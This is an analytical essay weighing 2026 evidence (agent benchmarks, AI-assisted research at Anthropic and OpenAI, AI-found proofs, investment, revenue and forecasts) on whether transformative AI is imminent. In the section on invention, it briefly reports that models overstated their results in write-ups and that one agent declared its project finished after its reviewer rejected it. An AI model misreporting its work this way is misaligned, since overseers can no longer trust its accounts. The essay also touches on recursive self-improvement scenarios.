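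OpenAI has measured something closer to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed, unaided, the research tasks that its own staff gave them:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

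An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's best figure. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and different ways of estimating task length. If performance improves as fast on real work as on METR's tests, a tenfold gap means that performance on real work lags by about a year.

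Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the gap is far larger and growing. He finds that benchmark-based estimates of horizons at 80% reliability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's imply. One of his comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes. He also finds that this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted.

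Part of Naam's gap comes from how he estimated the benchmark horizons. He converted scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and got 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models in September. METR's longest measured horizon in November was about the same, but at only 50% reliability. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so the conversion probably gives figures that are too high.

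An 80% standard is also hard to interpret for real work. Some tasks that researchers delegate will be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete without asking questions. If one task in five were like that, no agent could succeed on more than 80%. Naam discusses this objection. How much of the gap it explains depends on how common such tasks are.

The table gives a different impression of growth from Naam's. By October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had done in March on tasks half as long. If success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the length agents could handle at a given success rate grew about three- to sevenfold in seven months. METR's doubling time would give about fourfold growth over the same period. This crude calculation uses only four percentages and cannot show whether agents improved or people got better at delegating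 to them. But it does not suggest that performance on messy work stayed flat while benchmark scores rose.

A plausible reason for the gap is that developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but the best models' designs had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

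Success on much longer tasks would be surprising if current methods shared the weakness of the early ones, so it is evidence that transformative AI is near. Success on tidy tasks alone is much weaker evidence. Driverless cars showed that getting from a demonstration to dependable service can take a long time, and we would expect a large gap between tests and ordinary work if transformative AI were decades away. The same gap could also exist a year or two before transformative AI arrives, if it is closing as fast as OpenAI's figures suggest.

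### AI that does AI research

No program of the 1960s or 1980s did a large share of the work of building its successor. If current models do, progress could speed up, because each generation would help build the next one sooner. Full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, has not happened, but the evidence for partial automation of that work is much stronger than it was a year ago.

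Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

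None of this shows that research is going faster. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, but heavy use could produce a lot of low-value work. OpenAI's staff complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Even so, the median respondent in a survey of 101 of them would have given up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents.

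METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup.

This was not a controlled experiment, and other changes at the company could have contributed. Outsiders cannot judge how much, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and suggests that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, which is a lot to infer from one redacted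 estimate.

OpenAI's figures also show an acceleration. The company measured how well 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, predicted text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding four years. AI assistance could have caused this, but so could larger training runs or better data, and only the most recent models show the faster decline.

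The models have done much worse on direct tests of invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two of them to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that was new to the models. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but the human method was not new to them, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

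*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two questions that human researchers had already investigated but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Research & Development World reports that the agents were bad at abandoning failed approaches. Each spent less than half of its $3,000 budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewing tool had rejected the paper again.

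Agents showed a similar weakness when Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked them to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. No agent found a fundamentally new method, but Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the others by choosing, running and interpreting their experiments well.

These failures are real but easy to overstate. Epoch AI's test used a successful method picked from the work of a whole field, and most human researchers would probably fail to match it on the same budget. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two cases. All three tests also used models that their developers have since replaced. A fair comparison would give human researchers the same questions, money and time.

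Evidence that AI speeds up research is compatible with evidence that it is weak at invention. Most research consists of writing code, running experiments and checking results, so AI could nearly double the pace while people still supplied the best ideas. Whether that would lead to transformative AI within a few years depends on how much further existing methods can go. If they are enough, AI's weakness at invention may not matter for long. If another advance as important as deep learning is necessary, that weakness could mean transformative AI is not imminent.

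A doubling of research speed through AI would be the feature of today's evidence least likely to occur if transformative AI were not imminent, because the doubling would itself tend to bring transformative AI closer. It is also the feature for which outsiders have the least reliable evidence.

### Whether mathematics is another chess

The most famous results of 2026 are in mathematics. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the proof's construction completely new.

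In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week. Alpöge guided the approach at first but said that Claude had moved far ahead by the end.

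The Unique Games proof also has a Lean version. Some of OpenAI's other results were less secure. The company withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

The founders of AI wrongly expected a machine that could play great chess to have much of human intelligence. Experts may have made the same mistake about mathematics. Those surveyed in 2016 expected machines to start proving theorems worthy of the top journals in more than forty years, at roughly the time they outperformed people at every task. They started much sooner, so either human-level machines are closer than those experts thought, or research mathematics is easier for machines than its difficulty for people suggests.

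Some features of mathematics favour the second explanation. Like chess, it has exact rules, and a problem's statement contains nearly everything needed to solve it. A proof checker can give the machine reliable feedback as often as needed. Few managers, doctors or scientists can find out so quickly and easily whether they are right.

Mathematics also differs from chess in that fast search alone could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because there is no short list of legal moves and a proof may need ideas that nobody has defined yet. Deep Blue's victory came without progress in other domains, while language models have improved at programming and freelance work as well as mathematics. The founders of AI had to assume that skill at chess would carry over to other tasks. Researchers can now test whether skill at mathematics carries over, and so far it seems to do so well for other work that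 a computer can check and less well for work that it can't.

In September 2026, before either proof appeared, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but objected that companies were using famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the understanding that mathematicians want.

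The medallists were defending the purpose of their subject, not arguing that human-level machines are far away. But their statement suggests a limit on what the proofs can show, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, develop theories and explain them to others. Proving a given statement may be like reading scans in radiology, an important and difficult part of the job that machines can master well before the rest.

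The proofs are still some evidence that machine intelligence is imminent, since no earlier system produced original work of this depth in a field where people had tried for so long. But the chess precedent is a good reason to give less weight to how surprising they seem. They would be stronger evidence if the same kind of model did equally well in subjects without a proof checker.

### The features side by side

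| Feature | Earlier demonstrations | Evidence of 2026 | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problems | Blocks, puzzles and elementary logic, though XCON did real work | 41.3% success on paid freelance projects | Mainly more impressive |
| Breadth | A separate system for each task | One model does many unrelated kinds of work, but learns little from practice | Less likely without imminence |
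| Measured trend | Chess programs barely improved in nine years | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months | Somewhat less likely |
| Scaling up | Search grew exponentially with the length of the solution | Success on much longer tasks, with a large gap on messy ones | Less likely for length, little change for messy work |
| Help with AI research | Almost none | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, but poor results on invention | Much less likely, if AI caused the acceleration |
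| Famous intellectual feats | Chess | Proofs of two major conjectures | Less likely, with a discount for the chess mistake |

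## Investment, revenue and forecasts as evidence

People who think transformative AI is close also cite investment in AI, the revenue it earns and well-informed people's forecasts of when it will arrive. These are new evidence only if they add something to what we already know from AI's capabilities, because most investors, customers and forecasters have seen the same demonstrations as everyone else.

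### The scale of investment

Typical estimates put AI investment in 1985, during the expert-systems boom, at about $1 billion, or 0.02% of American GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together make more than $800 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That is around 2.5% of American GDP, roughly a hundred times the share in 1985. The comparison is loose, because some of the money has nothing to do with AI and the companies spend some of it abroad. But even half of it would be about fifty times the 1985 share.

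The same five companies have promised to spend far more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reports an October count by Bloomberg. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have not started, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Some of those orders are not for data centres, and each company reports its commitments differently.

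Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American data-centre build-out to cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. At an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, it would be a larger boom than those in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications. The projection assumes that developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. The five companies' spending in 2025 and 2026, plus all their commitments, comes to less than half of the total. Other firms are building too, but much of the projected investment is still only planned.

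### What investors have to believe

Investors need only expect a profit to fund AI, and AI could be very profitable without being transformative. If it raised the world's annual output of about $120 trillion by 1%, and AI companies kept a quarter of the gain, they would earn $300 billion a year, a 10% return on $3 trillion. Replacing worn-out or obsolete chips might cost another $400 billion a year, which would raise the necessary gain to a little over 2%. Electricity and wages would raise it further, but it would still be far smaller than the gain from the industrial revolution.

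Some investors may be betting on much more than that, but you can't tell from the size of the bet how likely they think it is, because a 5% chance of a fortyfold return is worth as much on average as a guaranteed doubling.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, argued that AI was probably in a financial bubble. One commenter replied that high share prices did not require even a 10% chance of AGI in the near future, since models that made office workers much more productive would be enough. The poster, who had read every analyst's report they could find, agreed that the market was not pricing in AGI. They compared investment to chess, which machines mastered without being close to human-level general intelligence.

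Large investments have also gone into technologies, such as expert systems and driverless cars, that changed less than their backers promised or took much longer to change things. Railways did transform the American economy, but many of their investors still lost their money. Tiarsmith (2026) recounts in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than a hundred railroads and set off a five-year depression.

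Investment matters more as a cause of progress than as a sign of what investors believe. It pays for chips and experiments, and MacAskill argued in 2025 that such a surge can happen only once. The five companies' capital spending has grown by about 42% a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach a tenth of American GDP in about five years, so growth will probably have to slow by the early 2030s. If transformative AI requires more computing power, it is more likely to arrive during the surge than in the decade afterwards. But the trend in time horizons and Davidson's prior based on computing power already include much of this effect.

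### The share-price falls of autumn 2026

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

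None of those worries is about whether the models are improving. On the day technology shares crashed, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Two weeks later Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, and by 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price. Investors had become more doubtful about some AI companies, particularly chipmakers, but had not given up on the technology.

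The worries about financing have some basis. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time. They have increasingly turned to borrowing and leases. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees warned in *Financing the AI boom* that the boom depended on AI companies meeting high expectations for earnings, and that share prices had run far ahead of prices in debt markets. Lenders have less reason for excitement than shareholders because they are owed the same amount however well the borrower does.

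According to the forum post, a burst bubble would be "a strong signal" that optimism about AI had been misplaced. Whether it would be depends on why the bubble burst. If customers cancelled their subscriptions because the tools did not work, the crash would be good evidence against imminent transformative AI, since a technology that cannot do ordinary office work will not soon do nearly all of it. A crash caused by rising interest rates or the failure of a heavily indebted data-centre company would be evidence about debt rather than about the technology.

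An alarm is false if the predicted machine doesn't arrive in the period named, so a crash alone could not make it false. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 while expert systems were still saving companies money. But a long crash could delay human-level machines by cutting the money for training and research. A forecast of 2028 might then fail even if the forecaster had judged the technology correctly.

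### The newest forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published the most detailed recent forecast on 10 November for the AI Futures Project. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that a system better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even the most optimistic of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

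They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in general capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
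| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate for November 2026 | February 2027 |

Their largest single source was METR's report on Anthropic. The pace had risen to 1.9 times the old rate, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Both inputs are uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the forecast, explains that METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation and relied on an internal index that combines many test scores. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. Depending on METR's assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the new pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one. At 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be only about 8%, which would remove much of the reason for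 the new dates.

The group's own model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A result that unlikely is a reason to doubt METR's estimate as well as the model. The method that produced the February 2027 date assumes the estimate is right, because it discards every simulated future in which the estimate is wrong.

The group's record is better than a single large revision might suggest. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. People who simply keep postponing a prediction don't usually move it earlier, but the changes in both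 directions do mean that the forecasts are sensitive to the latest news.

Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which few people could do. His colleague Shane Legg's forecast of 2028 is for a less demanding kind of AGI.

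### The sceptics

Many specialists still expect a much longer wait, as the median of 2050 from the LEAP panel in spring 2026 shows. The forum post of December 2025 collected several of the best-known arguments:

- Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said that the age of scaling was over and that the field had returned to fundamental research. He called the ability of neural networks to generalise "inadequate".
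- Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's work on self-driving software, thought that AI agents that worked well were about a decade away.
- Toby Ord calculated that one more improvement as large as the step between GPT generations would take a million times as much total training computation, if it had to come from reinforcement learning alone.
- In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI.

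The past year has weakened some of these arguments. Karpathy's estimate of a decade already looks too long, at least for software and research, given OpenAI's results with agents on its own research tasks. Ord's calculation covered one way of using more computing power, with the training methods of 2025. Progress could continue through better methods, and time horizons have grown faster since then.

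Sutskever's criticism has held up better. Epoch AI's card-game experiment, in which models hardly improved with practice, is the kind of result he would expect. If learning from limited experience requires a new idea, nobody can predict from test-score trends when someone will have it. The survey fits this view, but its respondents answered before the advances of 2026. One commenter on the post also pointed out that "unlikely" can mean a chance above 10%, which many people would consider high for something so important.

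### Who gains from belief

Company leaders benefit when people think AGI is near, because the belief attracts investors and staff and makes a company look too important to ignore. Suppose the head of an AI company would predict AGI within a few years 90% of the time if it was coming and 60% of the time if it was not. Hearing the prediction would then multiply the odds that AGI was coming by only 1.5. Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence to redact, and it also had an interest in the conclusions because it was about to sell shares.

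The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have different motives from people selling AI. They want companies to pause or slow down, and early dates make their case more urgent. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, reacted to the new dates with fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网. Sceptics have interests too. Sutskever left OpenAI to found a company that has to compete through research ideas because it cannot match its larger rivals' spending.

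### Five signs or one

If five independent signs each had a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio would be 32. The signs discussed here are far from independent. An impressive model attracts money, leads forecasters to bring their dates forward and produces headlines, which attract more money. If the model is misleading, all the other signs will be misleading in the same way.

A standard formula for measurements with related errors shows roughly how much this matters. If the errors of *n* equally strong signs have a correlation of *r*, the signs count as about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five signs count as about 1.7, and their combined ratio is 3.2 instead of 32. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2, and the ratio is 2.3. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high.

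METR published its report on 5 November 2026. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days later, mainly because of that report, and on 12 November 凤凰网 reported in a headline that superhuman AI researchers might arrive the next year. Most of the evidence behind all three came from one estimate about one company, Anthropic, though someone who saw them all might have thought they were independent. Much of the other information behind the new forecast also came from Anthropic.

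Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) predicted when AI would replace a company's human programmers by extending three trends: time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the settings for each method himself, and all three fed into the same model. The forecasters acknowledged in a footnote that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings. Less than three months later, they moved their dates considerably.

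### Revenue from paying users

Revenue is probably better evidence than investment or forecasts. A company can pay for an AI system to write software without having any opinion about AGI, and it can stop paying if the software is bad. Sales also partly reduce the worry that models do well on tidy tests but badly on real work.

*Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 briefing by the European think tank CFG, argued that substantial revenue already distinguished AI from the dot-com bubble. At the time, OpenAI expected its 2024 revenue to be $3.7 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put its annualised revenue at the end of November 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly thirteen times as much. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, although *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* expected growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold. The two companies'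 totals are hard to compare because sales through partners can be counted in different ways. Axios reported in October that an earlier figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had counted these sales in full, as Anthropic does.

AI sales have grown less than AI investment as a share of GDP. In 1988 the AI industry had sales in the billions. If sales were $2 billion, they equaled about 0.04% of American GDP. OpenAI's revenue alone is now about 0.16%, four times that share, and adding Anthropic and other sellers would raise the multiple considerably. But investment has grown about a hundredfold as a share of GDP since 1985, and much of today's spending therefore depends on future sales.

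Revenue also depends partly on enthusiasm. Companies may buy AI because their competitors do, and start-ups may pay for it with money from investors who believe in AGI. Prices may also be too low to last. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Some of its spending went to developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its current ones below cost. But it does mean that users have not yet shown they would pay enough to cover the company's full costs.

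The link between revenue and capability is also loose. According to the August update, the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's index of general capability. Anthropic's internal index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If the two scales match and the relationship still held, the leading company's revenue would be growing more than eightyfold a year. OpenAI's revenue barely changed in October and November while its models kept improving, although the company says it is "rapidly growing".

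Two flat months are too short a period to establish a slowdown, and customers may have moved to Anthropic. But if revenue growth stopped across the industry for a year or more while models kept scoring higher on tests, that would be stronger evidence against imminent machine intelligence than any fall in share prices so far. Continued growth is weaker evidence in favour, because narrow systems such as XCON were also worth paying for. Sales are good evidence that today's systems do useful work, though the results on freelance projects and OpenAI's own research tasks already give some reason to believe this.

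## How large a likelihood ratio today's evidence supports

The hardest term to estimate in the likelihood ratio is the probability of today's evidence if transformative AI is not imminent, because "not imminent" covers very different futures. Today's systems would be very surprising if AI were going to plateau well short of human ability, but not at all surprising if it were going to keep improving while its effects on the world took decades.

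### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the strongest alternative to the view that transformative AI is imminent. They call AI a "normal technology", which makes them sound more sceptical than they are. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, but over decades.

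Narayanan gave the reasons in a July 2026 conference talk, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A technology goes through four stages: better methods, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the new tools. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners first tried replacing their steam engines with electric power, which did not work well. The benefits of electricity took about 40 years to develop, because owners had to rearrange their factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks this reorganisation has hardly begun for AI, even in software.

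Software also shows why a more capable model may not increase output much. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and changed nothing else, engineers would finish their work only one and a half times as fast. In translation, a more extreme case, machines nearly matched people almost a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable.

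Unreliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always complete the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A company could safely hand work to the first agent but not the second. Narayanan's team found that leading models became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

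Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect impressive AI systems. In a 2025 guide to their view, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of that view, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. In Bayesian terms, they claim that evidence of capability is about as likely if their view is right as if machine intelligence is imminent, so its likelihood ratio is about 1.

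That claim is too strong. The guide also said that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, although it did not treat this as central. By July 2026, Narayanan thought some form of recursive self-improvement was achievable in a laboratory. He also said that, with a few exceptions in narrow areas, language models seemed nowhere close to the creative leaps that connect distant ideas. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which included a new construction, appeared three months later. Mathematics may be one of his exceptions, but these events were still less likely on his view than on the view that transformative AI was close.

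The main disagreement is about whether progress inside a laboratory is enough. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the *AI 2027* scenario, in which superintelligence develops in relative isolation, with Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which each advance depends on experience using the last one. Narayanan points out that a self-improving AI would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients.

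Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to them, quotes their example of a sepsis-detection program that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This is good evidence that hospitals need to be cautious, but the failure of a weak program is a poor guide to how quickly they would adopt a much better one.

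Economic figures could distinguish between the two views better than another impressive model could. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observations that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. These figures fit their view, but a transformation a few years away might not show up in the statistics yet. If the probability of seeing such figures were 90% on their view and 60% if transformative AI were imminent, the figures would reduce the odds of imminence relative to their view by a third.

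Narayanan also agrees that AGI is already here in one sense, because existing models could transform the economy once people removed the obstacles. If AI counts as transformative as soon as a sufficiently capable system exists, his view is a version of the claim that transformative AI is imminent. It competes with that claim only if AI must change the world before it counts as transformative.

### How a good rival lowers the ratio

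Suppose that evidence like today's has the following probabilities. They are illustrations, since nobody can measure them:

- 0.8 if transformative AI is imminent
- 0.4 if AI becomes very capable but its effects are slow
- 0.02 if AI reaches a plateau

The evidence has a probability of 0.8 under imminence, 0.4 under slow effects and 0.02 under a plateau. It therefore favours imminence over a plateau by a factor of 40, but over slow effects by a factor of only 2. If slow effects and a plateau are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the evidence without imminence is the average of 0.4 and 0.02, or 0.21. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.21, or about 3.8.

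The combined ratio of 3.8 is much closer to 2 than to 40 because Bayes' rule averages the probabilities of the evidence, not the ratios, so the hypothesis that explains the evidence better dominates the average. Even if a plateau made the evidence impossible, the ratio would rise only to 4. It depends far more on how much of the probability of "not imminent" we assign to slow effects. The ratio would be about 14 if that share were 10%, and 2.2 if it were 90%.

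People can therefore agree about AI's progress and still disagree about what it means. Someone who starts with a 20% chance of imminence, 40% for slow effects and 40% for a plateau ends with 49%, 49% and 2%. Imminence and slow effects have both become more probable, so believers in either could correctly say that events had supported them.

More evidence of the same kind would also be less informative. Once the first piece has nearly ruled out a plateau, "not imminent" mostly means slow effects. A second, independent piece with the same three probabilities would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.1. Another famous proof would now probably be less informative about when transformative AI will arrive than a sharp change in employment or economic growth would be.

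The ratio is higher for human-level machine intelligence, because human-level machines might arrive soon and still change the world slowly. Suppose this happens in a quarter of the slow-effects cases, and that the evidence has a probability of 0.8 in those cases too. The evidence must then have a probability of about 0.27 in the other three quarters to keep the overall figure for slow effects at 0.4. With the same starting probabilities as before, the ratio for human-level machines is about 6.4.

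The historical count gave a ceiling of roughly 10 on the likelihood ratio for evidence this strong. But AI systems were weak in the decades it covered, so those decades resemble a plateau. None of them had very capable AI with slow effects, so the count cannot show how likely today's evidence would be in such a world.

### Whether the signs had to appear

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill assumed that people at the most influential time would certainly have evidence of it. The equivalent assumption for AI is a detection rate of 1. But Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that advanced AI could arrive without a clear warning. He explained that a fire alarm both tells people about a fire and makes it socially acceptable to leave. In one experiment, most people who were alone in a room filling with smoke reported it, but most of those sitting with others who ignored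 the smoke did not. Yudkowsky expected no such alarm for AI, so experts might keep disagreeing until very late.

Yudkowsky's historical examples include people who doubted a breakthrough shortly before achieving it themselves. Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was only about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction with uranium, and in 1942 he ran the first reactor. Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong, so we cannot use them to estimate how often experts make this mistake. Fermi's estimate may even have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen. But the examples do show that the detection rate is below 1.

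The figure of 0.8 already allows for transformative AI arriving without clear public signs. Suppose that signs like today's would precede imminent transformative AI 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, it would come from a secret project or a sudden new idea, and the public evidence beforehand would look much as it does on a plateau, where evidence like today's has a probability of 0.02. If transformative AI is imminent, the probability of evidence like today's is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.8. If arrivals with and without such signs were equally common, that probability would be 0.51, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 3.8 to 2.4.

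Yudkowsky's argument matters more when there are no signs. If the probability of seeing such evidence when machine intelligence is imminent were 0.8, its absence would cut the odds of imminence to about a quarter of what they were. If the probability were 0.51, its absence would cut them only to about 60%, so a quiet period would be much less reassuring. The lower probability also makes today's evidence a little less alarming.

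The LEAP panel's median date of 2050 would be strong evidence against imminence if specialists reliably recognised an approaching breakthrough. But if most of them would expect a long wait in 60% of cases where transformative AI was imminent and 80% of cases where it was not, their opinion would reduce the odds of imminence by only a quarter.

### Sceptical, middle and confident estimates

The three estimates below all assume that today's evidence has a probability of 0.8 if transformative AI is imminent and 0.02 if AI plateaus, and they weight slow effects and a plateau equally. They differ only in the probability they assign to the evidence if AI's effects are slow. The last two columns give the probability of imminent transformative AI given this evidence, for two priors. A prior of 5% is close to Davidson's updated figure for AGI by 2036. All the numbers are illustrative.

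| Estimate | Probability of the evidence if effects are slow | Likelihood ratio | Result from a 5% prior | Result from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.8 | 2.0 | 9% | 33% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 3.8 | 17% | 49% |
| Confident | 0.06 | 20 | 51% | 83% |

The sceptical and confident estimates differ on whether AI could do a large share of AI research for decades without transforming the world. The sceptical estimate assumes that it easily could, because the main obstacles are outside the laboratory. The confident one assumes that it almost certainly could not, because each generation of AI would help build a better one until those obstacles no longer mattered.

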